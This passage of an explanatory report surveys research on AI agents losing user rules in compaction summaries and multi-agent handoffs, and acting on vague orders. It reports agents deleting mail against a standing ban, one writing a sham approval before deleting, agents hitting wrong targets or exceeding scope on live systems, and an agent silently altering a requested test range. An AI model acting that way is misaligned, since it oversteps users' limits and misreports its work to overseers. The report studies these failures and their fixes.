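Real histories are much longer than Chen's, but summaries stay about the same size. In a larger study, Wang and colleagues found that histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to between about 350 and 860 tokens, and histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same length. They inserted 15 standing instructions into such histories, including "use metric, not imperial" and a ban on sending emails without showing the draft first. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. In tool-using histories of only 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived with the better summarisers.

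An instruction's position also affected whether it survived compaction. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, on tool-using histories, 36% of instructions survived from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues think the reason is distance from the summary request, which comes at the end. Users usually state their conditions at the start, where survival was lowest. Adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38% in the same setting, and repeating an instruction helped up to about 30 repetitions.

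The 17% average is a poor guide to how many instructions a leading product keeps. It includes fairly small open models and methods that cut old text without summarising it, which kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in one test and 6.7% in another. The artificial set-up probably also lowers the share kept, because many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics stitched together, and an inserted rule about units of measurement may have little connection to the surrounding text.

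Salle and colleagues got a much higher figure from real work. In 44 sessions of programmers using Anthropic's Claude Code, they found 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction, and had Claude Sonnet 5 check each one against the next summary. It marked 81% as preserved. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked 75.5% as preserved.

Summaries lost 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. An agent can often recover a lost description by looking at the half-finished product. It can't recover "leave the payment code alone" this way, because the untouched code looks like any other code.

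Salle and colleagues argue that most tests of agents hide this loss. They ran four leading models in the same harness, OpenCode, on three benchmarks whose tasks take hours: reproducing the results of machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from its executable, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, and once or twice at the highest. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro's history rarely grew long enough to be compacted.

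The agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. It received these rules only once, in its first message. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agent was explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist.

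Some of that rise probably comes from the mix of models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, and none omitted all three. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, and 80% omitted all three. The GPT models also summarised their history more often, so they wrote most of the late summaries. But the loss also accumulates within a run, because once a summary omits a rule, the next one has nothing to copy it from.

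Scores can stay level because a benchmark has a fixed goal and the agent can reread its work in files. An agent that has forgotten half its reasoning can open the program it wrote and continue. The score measures the program, and a missing rule doesn't make the program worse.

Omitting a rule from a summary did not clearly make agents cheat more either. Among runs with no violations before the first compaction, Salle and colleagues counted how often agents broke each rule between one summary and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had omitted and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the programmers' sessions, agents broke 29% of the omitted requirements that came up again and 19% of the preserved ones. There were so few violations that either difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12 runs, in 10 of them before any compaction.

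These results don't contradict Chen's, because Chen's episodes always ended with a request to do the forbidden thing. In ordinary work an agent may never have occasion to break the rule, and half of the omitted requirements in the programmers' sessions never became relevant again. Yue's case was closer to Chen's design, since every message left in her inbox gave the agent a chance to break the rule.

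### What a summary can preserve

A short summary cannot hold everything in a long history, but the limit depends on what the model will later need to know. Tirmazi and colleagues state this precisely. A procedure *C* turns the history *X* into a summary *C*(*X*) of at most *B* bits before anyone knows the question *q* that the model will have to answer. A second procedure *I* then uses only the summary and the question to produce the answer *I*(*C*(*X*), *q*).

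Computer scientists have studied an equivalent problem since long before language models existed. Alice has *X* and Bob has *q*. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then answer the question without sending anything back. The length of the shortest message that suffices is called the one-way communication complexity of the problem. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for any set of possible questions and any tolerated error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is exactly as long as that message. Alice's method of writing the message is a *C* and Bob's method of answering is an *I*, so any pair of procedures that solves one problem solves the other with the same errors.

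Suppose Yue had told her agent, for each of 460 emails, whether to keep it. There are 2⁴⁶⁰ possible keep lists but fewer than 2⁴⁶⁰ different messages under 460 bits, so if the summary were that short, at least two lists would produce the same one. Those lists disagree about at least one email. However well the summary was written or read, the model would give the same answer about that email in both cases, and in one of them it would be wrong.

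The result also lets researchers compare a real product with the best possible summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. They explained in the prompt that the model would be tested only on whether a given address was on the list. In three trials, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly, no better than random guessing. With the full list in its input, it got 2% wrong.

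The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter, a standard way to store a set approximately, would get about a third of the questions wrong at that size, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. Much of the error was therefore unavoidable at that length, but the rest came from the model's choice of what to write. It described the general character of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages and its Montreal hockey content. That is normal for a summary but useless for checking whether a particular address was on the list. The researchers note that they tested only one service on one unusual task.

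A standing prohibition, unlike a list of 15,000 addresses, fits in even a short summary; Yue's condition was seven words long. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the loss of a rule. The model writing the summary has to predict which parts of the history will matter, and it favours those relevant to the next steps.

The theorem covers the information in a summary but not the work of extracting it, so a language model may be unable to write or decode a summary that is possible in principle. It also covers only a single compaction, though further ones can only lose more, and it assumes that later questions don't depend on the content of the summary. An agent that can reopen its files has another source of information, but this helps only if it knows what to look for, and an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to search for one. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file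 and put its location in the summary, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Putting the rule back

Because rules are short, the harness can store them separately and add them to the input again after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. In the experiment, pinning added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. It also did not make agents refuse too much. When Chen gave three models permitted versions of the same tasks, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents with the rule somewhere in their history.

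Someone or something has to recognise the rules before they can be protected. An operator who knows them in advance can put them in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses leave out of compaction. In Chen's tests, rules placed there lost none of their effect, but violations rose 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message. Yue typed hers as a message in the middle of a chat, as most people would.

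For such cases Wang and colleagues used a second, small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The harness appends the list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the inserted instructions survived this way, compared with 1% to 12% with the summarisers alone. Adding a sentence about constraints to the summary prompt kept no more than 38% in the chat histories. The small model did worst, at 88%, on instructions that limit the agent's actions, such as Yue's. It also can't record a condition the user never states.

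A model may not follow a rule even when the rule is in its input. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling an approval, then relied on it to delete a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same reply, then went on to delete eight messages. Chen's agents had to make one decision immediately after reading the rule, while these worked through the rest of a mailbox as the reminder moved further back in their context. The mail tools in the experiment carried out every deletion without a check. If the harness had held each deletion until the user pressed a button, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without any loss of mail, but that works only for rules about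 actions that software can recognise.

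## What is lost when one agent briefs another

When a job is too large for one agent, engineers often divide it among several. Each agent then works from a brief that another agent wrote, much as an agent works from its own summary after compaction.

In the usual arrangement, a lead agent receives the user's order, breaks it into parts and starts a sub-agent for each part with a tool call. The text of that call is the brief. The sub-agent starts with the brief but none of the lead agent's history, and sends back a report when it finishes. Information can be lost in both the brief and the report.

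Engineers accept this loss because sub-agents can work at the same time, each with a short input, which limits context rot. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked to identify the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

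Part of the gain from using multiple agents comes from more computation. Anthropic reports that an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. It does not report how well a single agent would do with that many tokens.

### The semiconductor shortage

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each interpretation was reasonable. The lead agent may have had context showing which period the user cared about, but the sub-agents had only the brief.

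Because the sub-agents were copies working from the same short, vague brief, they also had no basis for dividing the work. Human colleagues could have asked each other who was doing what, but Anthropic's sub-agents could not talk to each other. The lead agent could not redirect them either, because it waited for the whole group to finish.

Anthropic responded by teaching the lead agent how to delegate. Each brief now needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It also gave the lead agent rules about scale, such as using one sub-agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, because early versions had started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic says that agents without detailed briefs duplicate work, leave gaps or fail to find what they need. It gives no before-and-after figures for the fuller briefs, so the size of the improvement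 is unknown.

A longer brief still depends on the lead agent's guess about what the sub-agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, audited one system where the sub-agent that writes the code sees only what the lead agent puts in each call. The audit checked 292 builds for two elements of the required input and output format. In 29 of them (9.9%), the lead agent had the name of a required field but left it out of every brief. Most of these builds were for compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. Most handoff loss is hard to measure, according to the paper, so the true share of builds that lost something is probably higher.

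### A count of team failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of such failures. It draws on 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled 150 of the traces and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A language model then labelled the rest.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
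|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking | 24% | Wrong checks, missing or incomplete checks, stopping too early |

The group names make handoffs look more important than the detailed figures do. The most common problem in the second group, at 13.2% of all failures, is reasoning towards one action and then taking another, which an agent working alone can also do. Withheld information, ignored messages and not asking for clarification together make up just under 10% of all failures. Repeating a finished step counts as a specification failure, although the agent's brief may have been clear.

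In one trace, a supervisor agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address as the username. The second agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor about the problem. The login failed.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev, which simulates a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign that checked the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. The models are now old, and the shares may not carry over to other kinds of team. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification, the agents in the seven systems shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some of the 14 kinds of failure, such as loss of the conversation history, assume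 a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

### Repeated retelling

If a text passes through several agents, small changes can accumulate, as in the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back. After two rounds the load had become a single slab, and after ten the fine had gone to a bus. By the hundredth round, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

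The researchers broke each text into separate claims and had another model check how many the original supported. The supported share fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French, probably because the models' training data included much less Thai. In the most complicated chain, each round passed through four languages and drew on two models at random. By the tenth round, after fifty translations, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims. Rephrasing in English without translation also lost facts, though more steadily.

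Tighter prompts slowed the drift, and so did a lower temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. With almost no randomness, Llama's accuracy when translating through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A plausible reason is that a nearly deterministic translator soon reaches a text that stays the same when translated into French and back. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, so the speed of the drift is weak evidence of how fast it would be in leading models.

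### What does not get into the note

Agents in a chain usually have to pass on what they learn on the job. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this gets passed on, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to discover that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. The agent is scored from 0 to 5 on how close it gets to the goal. The layout changes every time, so only the rules are worth passing on, and all of them fit in 300 characters. With a note of the rules from the game's designer, the weakest of the six models in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without it.

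Liu compared one agent that played eight times and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. The chain lost between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what a single agent gained from its history. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt.

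Two further arrangements separate the causes. The table gives the average score of GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four of its eight attempts, on the ten games where it lost most:

| What the next attempt starts from | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Note of the same length, written from the record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
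| The same agent's own full history | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record does as well as the one that was there from the start, so copies of a model can replace each other without loss if they get all the text. This also counts against the idea that agents need to exchange internal representations, as Dwarkesh imagined, to avoid misunderstandings. Ordinary text was enough in these games, but the records were short, and on a long job the full record would bring back context rot.

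Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, access to the earlier records still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. This seems to be because some rules take several attempts to work out. An agent that sees a lamp change once doesn't know the change matters and leaves it out of its note, so the next agent has nothing to compare its own observation with. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

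Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open gave a score of 1.57, slightly worse than the plain request. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters gave a score of 3.83, since a longer note has room for observations that the writer cannot yet explain. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Anthropic does something similar with finished work. Its sub-agents save code and reports as files and pass only a reference to the lead agent, so the lead agent doesn't have to restate them.

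A handoff can also mention a requirement but make it sound optional. In experiments reported in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent correctly found that a task lacked a required approval, and a later agent had to act on a handoff without seeing the original policy. In one example, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the second agent tried to send the document. When the handoff kept the full condition unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the condition as binding, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

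These rates show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Sun and colleagues deliberately put pressure on the requirement, and their acting agent worked under a policy that did not treat a caveat alone as an obstacle. Their test of a repair is more informative. When they added the full condition to weakened handoffs that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time, the rate fell to zero.

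### Whether to split the work

On 12 June 2025, the day before Anthropic described its multi-agent system, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised against building such systems. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent that must clone the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the second builds a bird that moves wrongly. Sending both the original order would not be enough, because the lead agent has usually learned a good deal from the user and its tools before it divides the work. Even with the full history, neither sub-agent can see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may come out in different styles. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and agents working at the same time make them differently.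 Yan therefore recommends a single agent, with a model to compress its history on very long jobs.

The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic recommends splitting work among agents for valuable tasks that have many independent parts, involve more information than one context window can hold, or require many complex tools. It advises against splitting when the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, as in most coding. Yan had coding in mind, and he accepted sub-agents that only answer a well-defined question. Sub-agents that write parts of the same program are more likely to produce incompatible work than sub-agents that read different web pages.

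By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this works when the additional agents contribute advice and only one agent makes changes. A reviewing copy of Devin finds an average of two bugs per set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the first agent's history, partly because its input is then short. The figures don't show how many bugs a different model or a human reviewer would have found, so copies may still share blind spots.

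Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large tasks among other agents, which took the company more work than it expected. The managers tended to write orders as if the agents under them had the same information. They also wrote overly detailed orders about code they had not studied.

In theory, a single agent should never do worse than a team with the same budget, because a summary can't contain more about the task than the history it came from. This assumes that the single agent uses its whole history perfectly, which context rot prevents. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh the two losses against each other. Let ε(*c*) be the chance of a mistake at a step where the input is *c* tokens long, and let *g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − ε(*c*)). If each of *H* handoffs adds a loss *h*, then

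P(success) = exp(−Σ *g*(*c*ₜ) − *Hh*)

A single agent has no handoffs, but its input *c*ₜ keeps growing. Splitting the work among several agents resets *c*ₜ but adds a loss *h* for each of the *H* handoffs. In the paper's illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its input, which raises the chance of a mistake from about 1% at the first step to almost 5% at the twentieth. Each handoff has a loss of 0.02, so it spoils about 2% of jobs. With these invented figures, a single agent completes 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, and four agents with five transactions each do so 71% of the time. Each handoff would have to spoil about 9% of jobs for the single agent to do as well.

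Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. They measured context rot and handoff loss separately and predicted that splitting the work would start to help at about 10 transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction, but they ran nothing shorter than 20, so the predicted crossover is untested. A ledger also suits handoffs unusually well, because the agent knows from the start what the next one will need, and most of that fits in a short note. In Liu's games, the agents had to write their notes while they were still finding out what mattered.

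## Orders that leave something unsaid

An order can reach an agent intact and still lack something the agent needs to carry it out. Two agents can then fill the gap differently, as Claude Code and Codex did in a small physics experiment from May 2026. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, had both agents run the same test of a program that searches for gravitational waves. Each agent added 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated detector noise and counted how many the program found. A signal counted as found if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a measure of how far it stands out from the noise, was above 8.

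The first signals were so strong that both agents reported finding all 100. Inguglia then asked for weaker ones, with "SNR in [7,50]". Codex drew its signals from that range, and the program missed one, which came out at an SNR of 7.97. Claude Code drew from 8 to 48, and the program found all 100. Neither agent pointed out that the requested range began below the detection threshold or asked whether that was deliberate.

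The 7 could have been deliberate, because signals near the threshold show how the search behaves at its limit, or a slip by someone who only wanted to confirm that the search finds everything it should. Inguglia considers Codex more faithful to the instruction and thinks Claude Code treated the 7 as a human error, though that doesn't explain why the upper end became 48. The results differ by one signal, and a single pipeline run twice can't show which agent is more careful in general. But Claude Code's perfect score was nearly certain from the start, and a reader of the results would assume the search had passed the harder test.

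An underspecified goal is an instruction that leaves out something needed to act on it, so that more than one reading is reasonable. The wording may be ambiguous, as when a manager asks an agent to order paper for "the Leeds office" and the company has two offices in Leeds. The order may also be incomplete, as when the manager wants to spend no more than £200 but doesn't mention it. The agent will probably discover the two offices when it looks up the address, but it may never discover the spending limit, because the order makes sense without one. Agents can also act differently when an order is reworded without changing its meaning, but that is a separate problem, since it can happen even when the order is clear and complete.

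### Guessing the target

Companies increasingly let coding agents run live software systems, where a wrong guess can delete something that matters. In July 2026, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, introduced UnderSpecBench to measure how agents handle vague orders in this work. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and varied three properties of the order:

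- *Intent clarity* (four levels) is how plainly the order states the action. At the vaguest levels it gives little context and hints that the system is live.
- *Target certainty* (four levels) is how precisely the order identifies the object to act on, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- *Blast radius* (two levels) is whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

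This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 orders in all. All 32 versions of a task have the same files, tools and correct action, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers without human confirmation. After each run, a program compared the system's state with its state before the run.

The program recorded a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on some other object, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, which can happen even on the right object. A run can have both faults. The table gives percentages of all runs for the five set-ups:

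| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either fault | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

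Ji and colleagues' headline figure, that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most faults and the most safe successes because it acted in 83% of runs, while the two Haiku set-ups acted in fewer than half. When it acted, DeepSeek-v4 went wrong about as often as Haiku did.

Agents did worst when the order left the target unclear. When it named the object in full, 67.9% of their actions were safe successes. With the vaguest names, only 8.6% were, and 75.1% hit a wrong object. Several objects fit the vaguest names, so even a very capable agent will usually be wrong if it acts on them. Whether it acts at all is a better test of its judgement. On those orders, the five set-ups acted in between 36.4% and 81.3% of runs. Vague intent mattered less, lowering safe successes from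 50.9% to 29.4% of actions, because an agent can often work out what to do when there is only one possible target.

The blast radius of the operation made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the order was for a contained system and in 64.0% when it was for a shared one. The comparison had only these two levels, and only the wording conveyed the danger, but the effect was small in all five set-ups.

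How often agents exceeded their scope varied widely with the kind of system. On tasks that mostly change a single object, such as an entry in an issue tracker, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for a small group of tasks on infrastructure and monitoring. Changing a shared routing rule affects more than the one service named in the order, so an agent that correctly identifies the service can still do too much.

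Agents that held back rarely refused. Some asked a question, and others stopped after an analysis or a plan. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not when the operation was more dangerous. A vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three matching branches the user meant, whereas a dangerous order with one plausible reading doesn't.

The study tested small models from Anthropic and OpenAI and one model from DeepSeek, so the rates may not hold for the leading agents of late 2026. Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test of unsupervised agents and don't claim to predict how often accidents happen when people approve each step.

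### Missing goals, facts and limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares ambiguous orders with incomplete ones. It adapts 48 practical tasks, such as merging data and scheduling meetings, and gives each a full order and six defective versions. In each defective version, one of three things is either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which source to use), or the constraints (what the agent must not do).

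For example, one complete order tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal names the file and some restrictions but gives the agent no task.

The researchers ran five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times on every order, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and also obeyed the constraints in the full version of the order. The figures are percentages, except the loss, which is in percentage points:

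| Version of the order | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Loss against full order | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 64.0 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 57.1 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 42.8 | 5.8 |
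| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 4.9 |

An agent with no goal can do little except ask for one, yet agents asked in fewer than a third of the runs where the goal was missing. Nobody answered their questions, so runs in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failures. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same system's average result on the full order. This raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate for full orders. The estimate is generous because it assumes a perfect answer and ignores any damage done before the question.

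When the context was ambiguous, agents mostly obeyed the constraints but used an average of 181,000 tokens, compared with 107,000 for the full order. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to compare possible sources. A vague order can therefore lead to context rot too, since everything the agent reads while looking for the missing fact stays in its input.

The 0% for missing constraints reflects the design of the test more than the agents' judgement. In a scheduling task, the full order forbids opening private profiles and validation material. The version with missing constraints replaces this ban with an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful," so an agent that opened the forbidden packet was doing what the order suggested. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still forbids clearly secret material, although its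 tool descriptions present the packet as part of the submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke the rules in just over half of runs and asked in only 5.8%.

Whether an agent asks about a missing fact seems to depend on whether it can continue without that fact. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck, but one that doesn't know what is off limits can still finish the job. Agents missing only the limits finished as often as those given a full order.

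Success on complete orders was a poor predictor of success on defective ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the two highest success rates on complete orders but the two lowest average rates across the six defective versions. The harness also mattered, and its effect varied by model. On defective orders, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness but only 3.0% in OpenClaw.

Ji and colleagues had concluded that the tendency to ask for clarification depends mainly on the model, and that the harness determines whether the model acts on it. Across AM-Bench, asking varied more between harnesses than between models. Almost all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw, and without it the models differed more than the harnesses. Both studies found that the same model can ask questions in one product and not in another.

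### Treating the order as evidence

An agent may be able to fill a gap in an order from its own files, without asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that an agent should treat an order as evidence of what the user needs and work out the rest from the project. In the paper's example, payments at an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. By reading the logs, which the owner hasn't done, an agent can learn that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the reply got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

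Liu and colleagues examined 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that the agent already had enough evidence to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. For the other 48%, it would have had to ask or wait for the user to notice the omission.

To test this ability, the researchers built TiGanEval, a set of 64 software and research tasks. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover from the files or by running experiments. The opening order covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. Each task also has a version with a complete order. On the first submission, the success rates of the eight strongest models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial order than with the complete one. GPT-5.6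 Sol, for instance, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

Success here means meeting all five requirements, which makes the drop look steeper than it does when measured by the share of requirements met. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 88.8% to 48.8%. It met only 31.9% when its prompt told it to follow the order literally, so telling a model to look beyond the order helps. The models did relatively worse on research tasks than on software. An unstated software requirement often causes an error when the agent runs the program, but an unstated rule about study design doesn't, so the agent has to find it in the records.

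Complaints from a simulated user helped less than one might expect. After each failed submission, the user described a visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice. The eight models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and 15% in the one after, but left 40% unfixed through both. Most often they fixed the case in the complaint and missed the rule behind it. In an audit of 100 failed runs, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own in 25, and in another 21 it ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it.

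The proposal depends on the agent having evidence of what the user meant, which Liu and colleagues made sure was available. In UnderSpecBench's vaguest orders, nothing in the files identifies the right branch, so an agent that treats the order as evidence and infers a target is guessing. Claude Code's change to the signal range shows another risk. It also went beyond the literal order to what it apparently took the physicist to want, and it removed the most informative part of the test. Unlike adding a check against double charging, which leaves the owner's request intact, replacing a number that the user wrote overrides the user's request. An agent that does this should at least report the change, as Inguglia recommends for any deviation from the instructions.

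### Why agents guess

Suppose an agent is sure of its reading with probability *p*. The right action is worth 1, the wrong action costs *L*, and stopping to ask costs *q* but then leads to the right action. Guessing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking is worth 1 − *q*, so asking is better when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *q*

If interrupting someone to ask reduces a job's value by 5% and a wrong guess loses only the job, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. If a wrong guess also destroys something worth 99 times as much as the job, the agent should ask when that chance exceeds 0.05%. Sensible agents would therefore ask far more often when a wrong guess could do much more damage, but the agents in UnderSpecBench didn't.

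Training may explain why. Developers often train agents on tasks that a program marks as finished or not. A correct guess scores 1. A wrong guess scores 0, and so does a run that ends with a question, because no user is there to answer it. In the formula, that makes *L* = 0 and *q* = 1, so the condition for asking becomes 1 − *p* > 1, which is never true. An agent trained this way does better by guessing, however unsure it is. Ji and colleagues give much the same explanation, though they didn't train any models to test it. They suggest rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear, with a stricter standard for actions that can't be undone.

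Training doesn't fully explain how often a model asks the user questions, since the same model sent the user questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for this, which makes asking one of its available actions.

### Asking too much and too little

People hand over long jobs so that they can do something else, so an agent that stops after ten minutes with a question may wait hours for the answer. Some questions are also pointless. When Inguglia launched Codex with a file of detailed instructions, it asked whether to run the pipeline, summarise the plan or review it for problems. It then didn't ask about the signal range, where a question would have been useful. Asking more questions therefore doesn't prove better judgement, and Huang and colleagues advise developers to track unnecessary interruptions as well.

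Frequent questions also wear out the person who answers them. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, and it gave this "approval fatigue" as a reason for a mode that asks less often. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but someone who has just approved fifty in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

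A user's answer can also be wrong. In TiGanEval, the user doesn't know the missing fact either, so the shop owner could only have told the agent to go ahead and retry the payments. An agent should therefore look for the fact first, and ask only if it can't find it and the choice matters.

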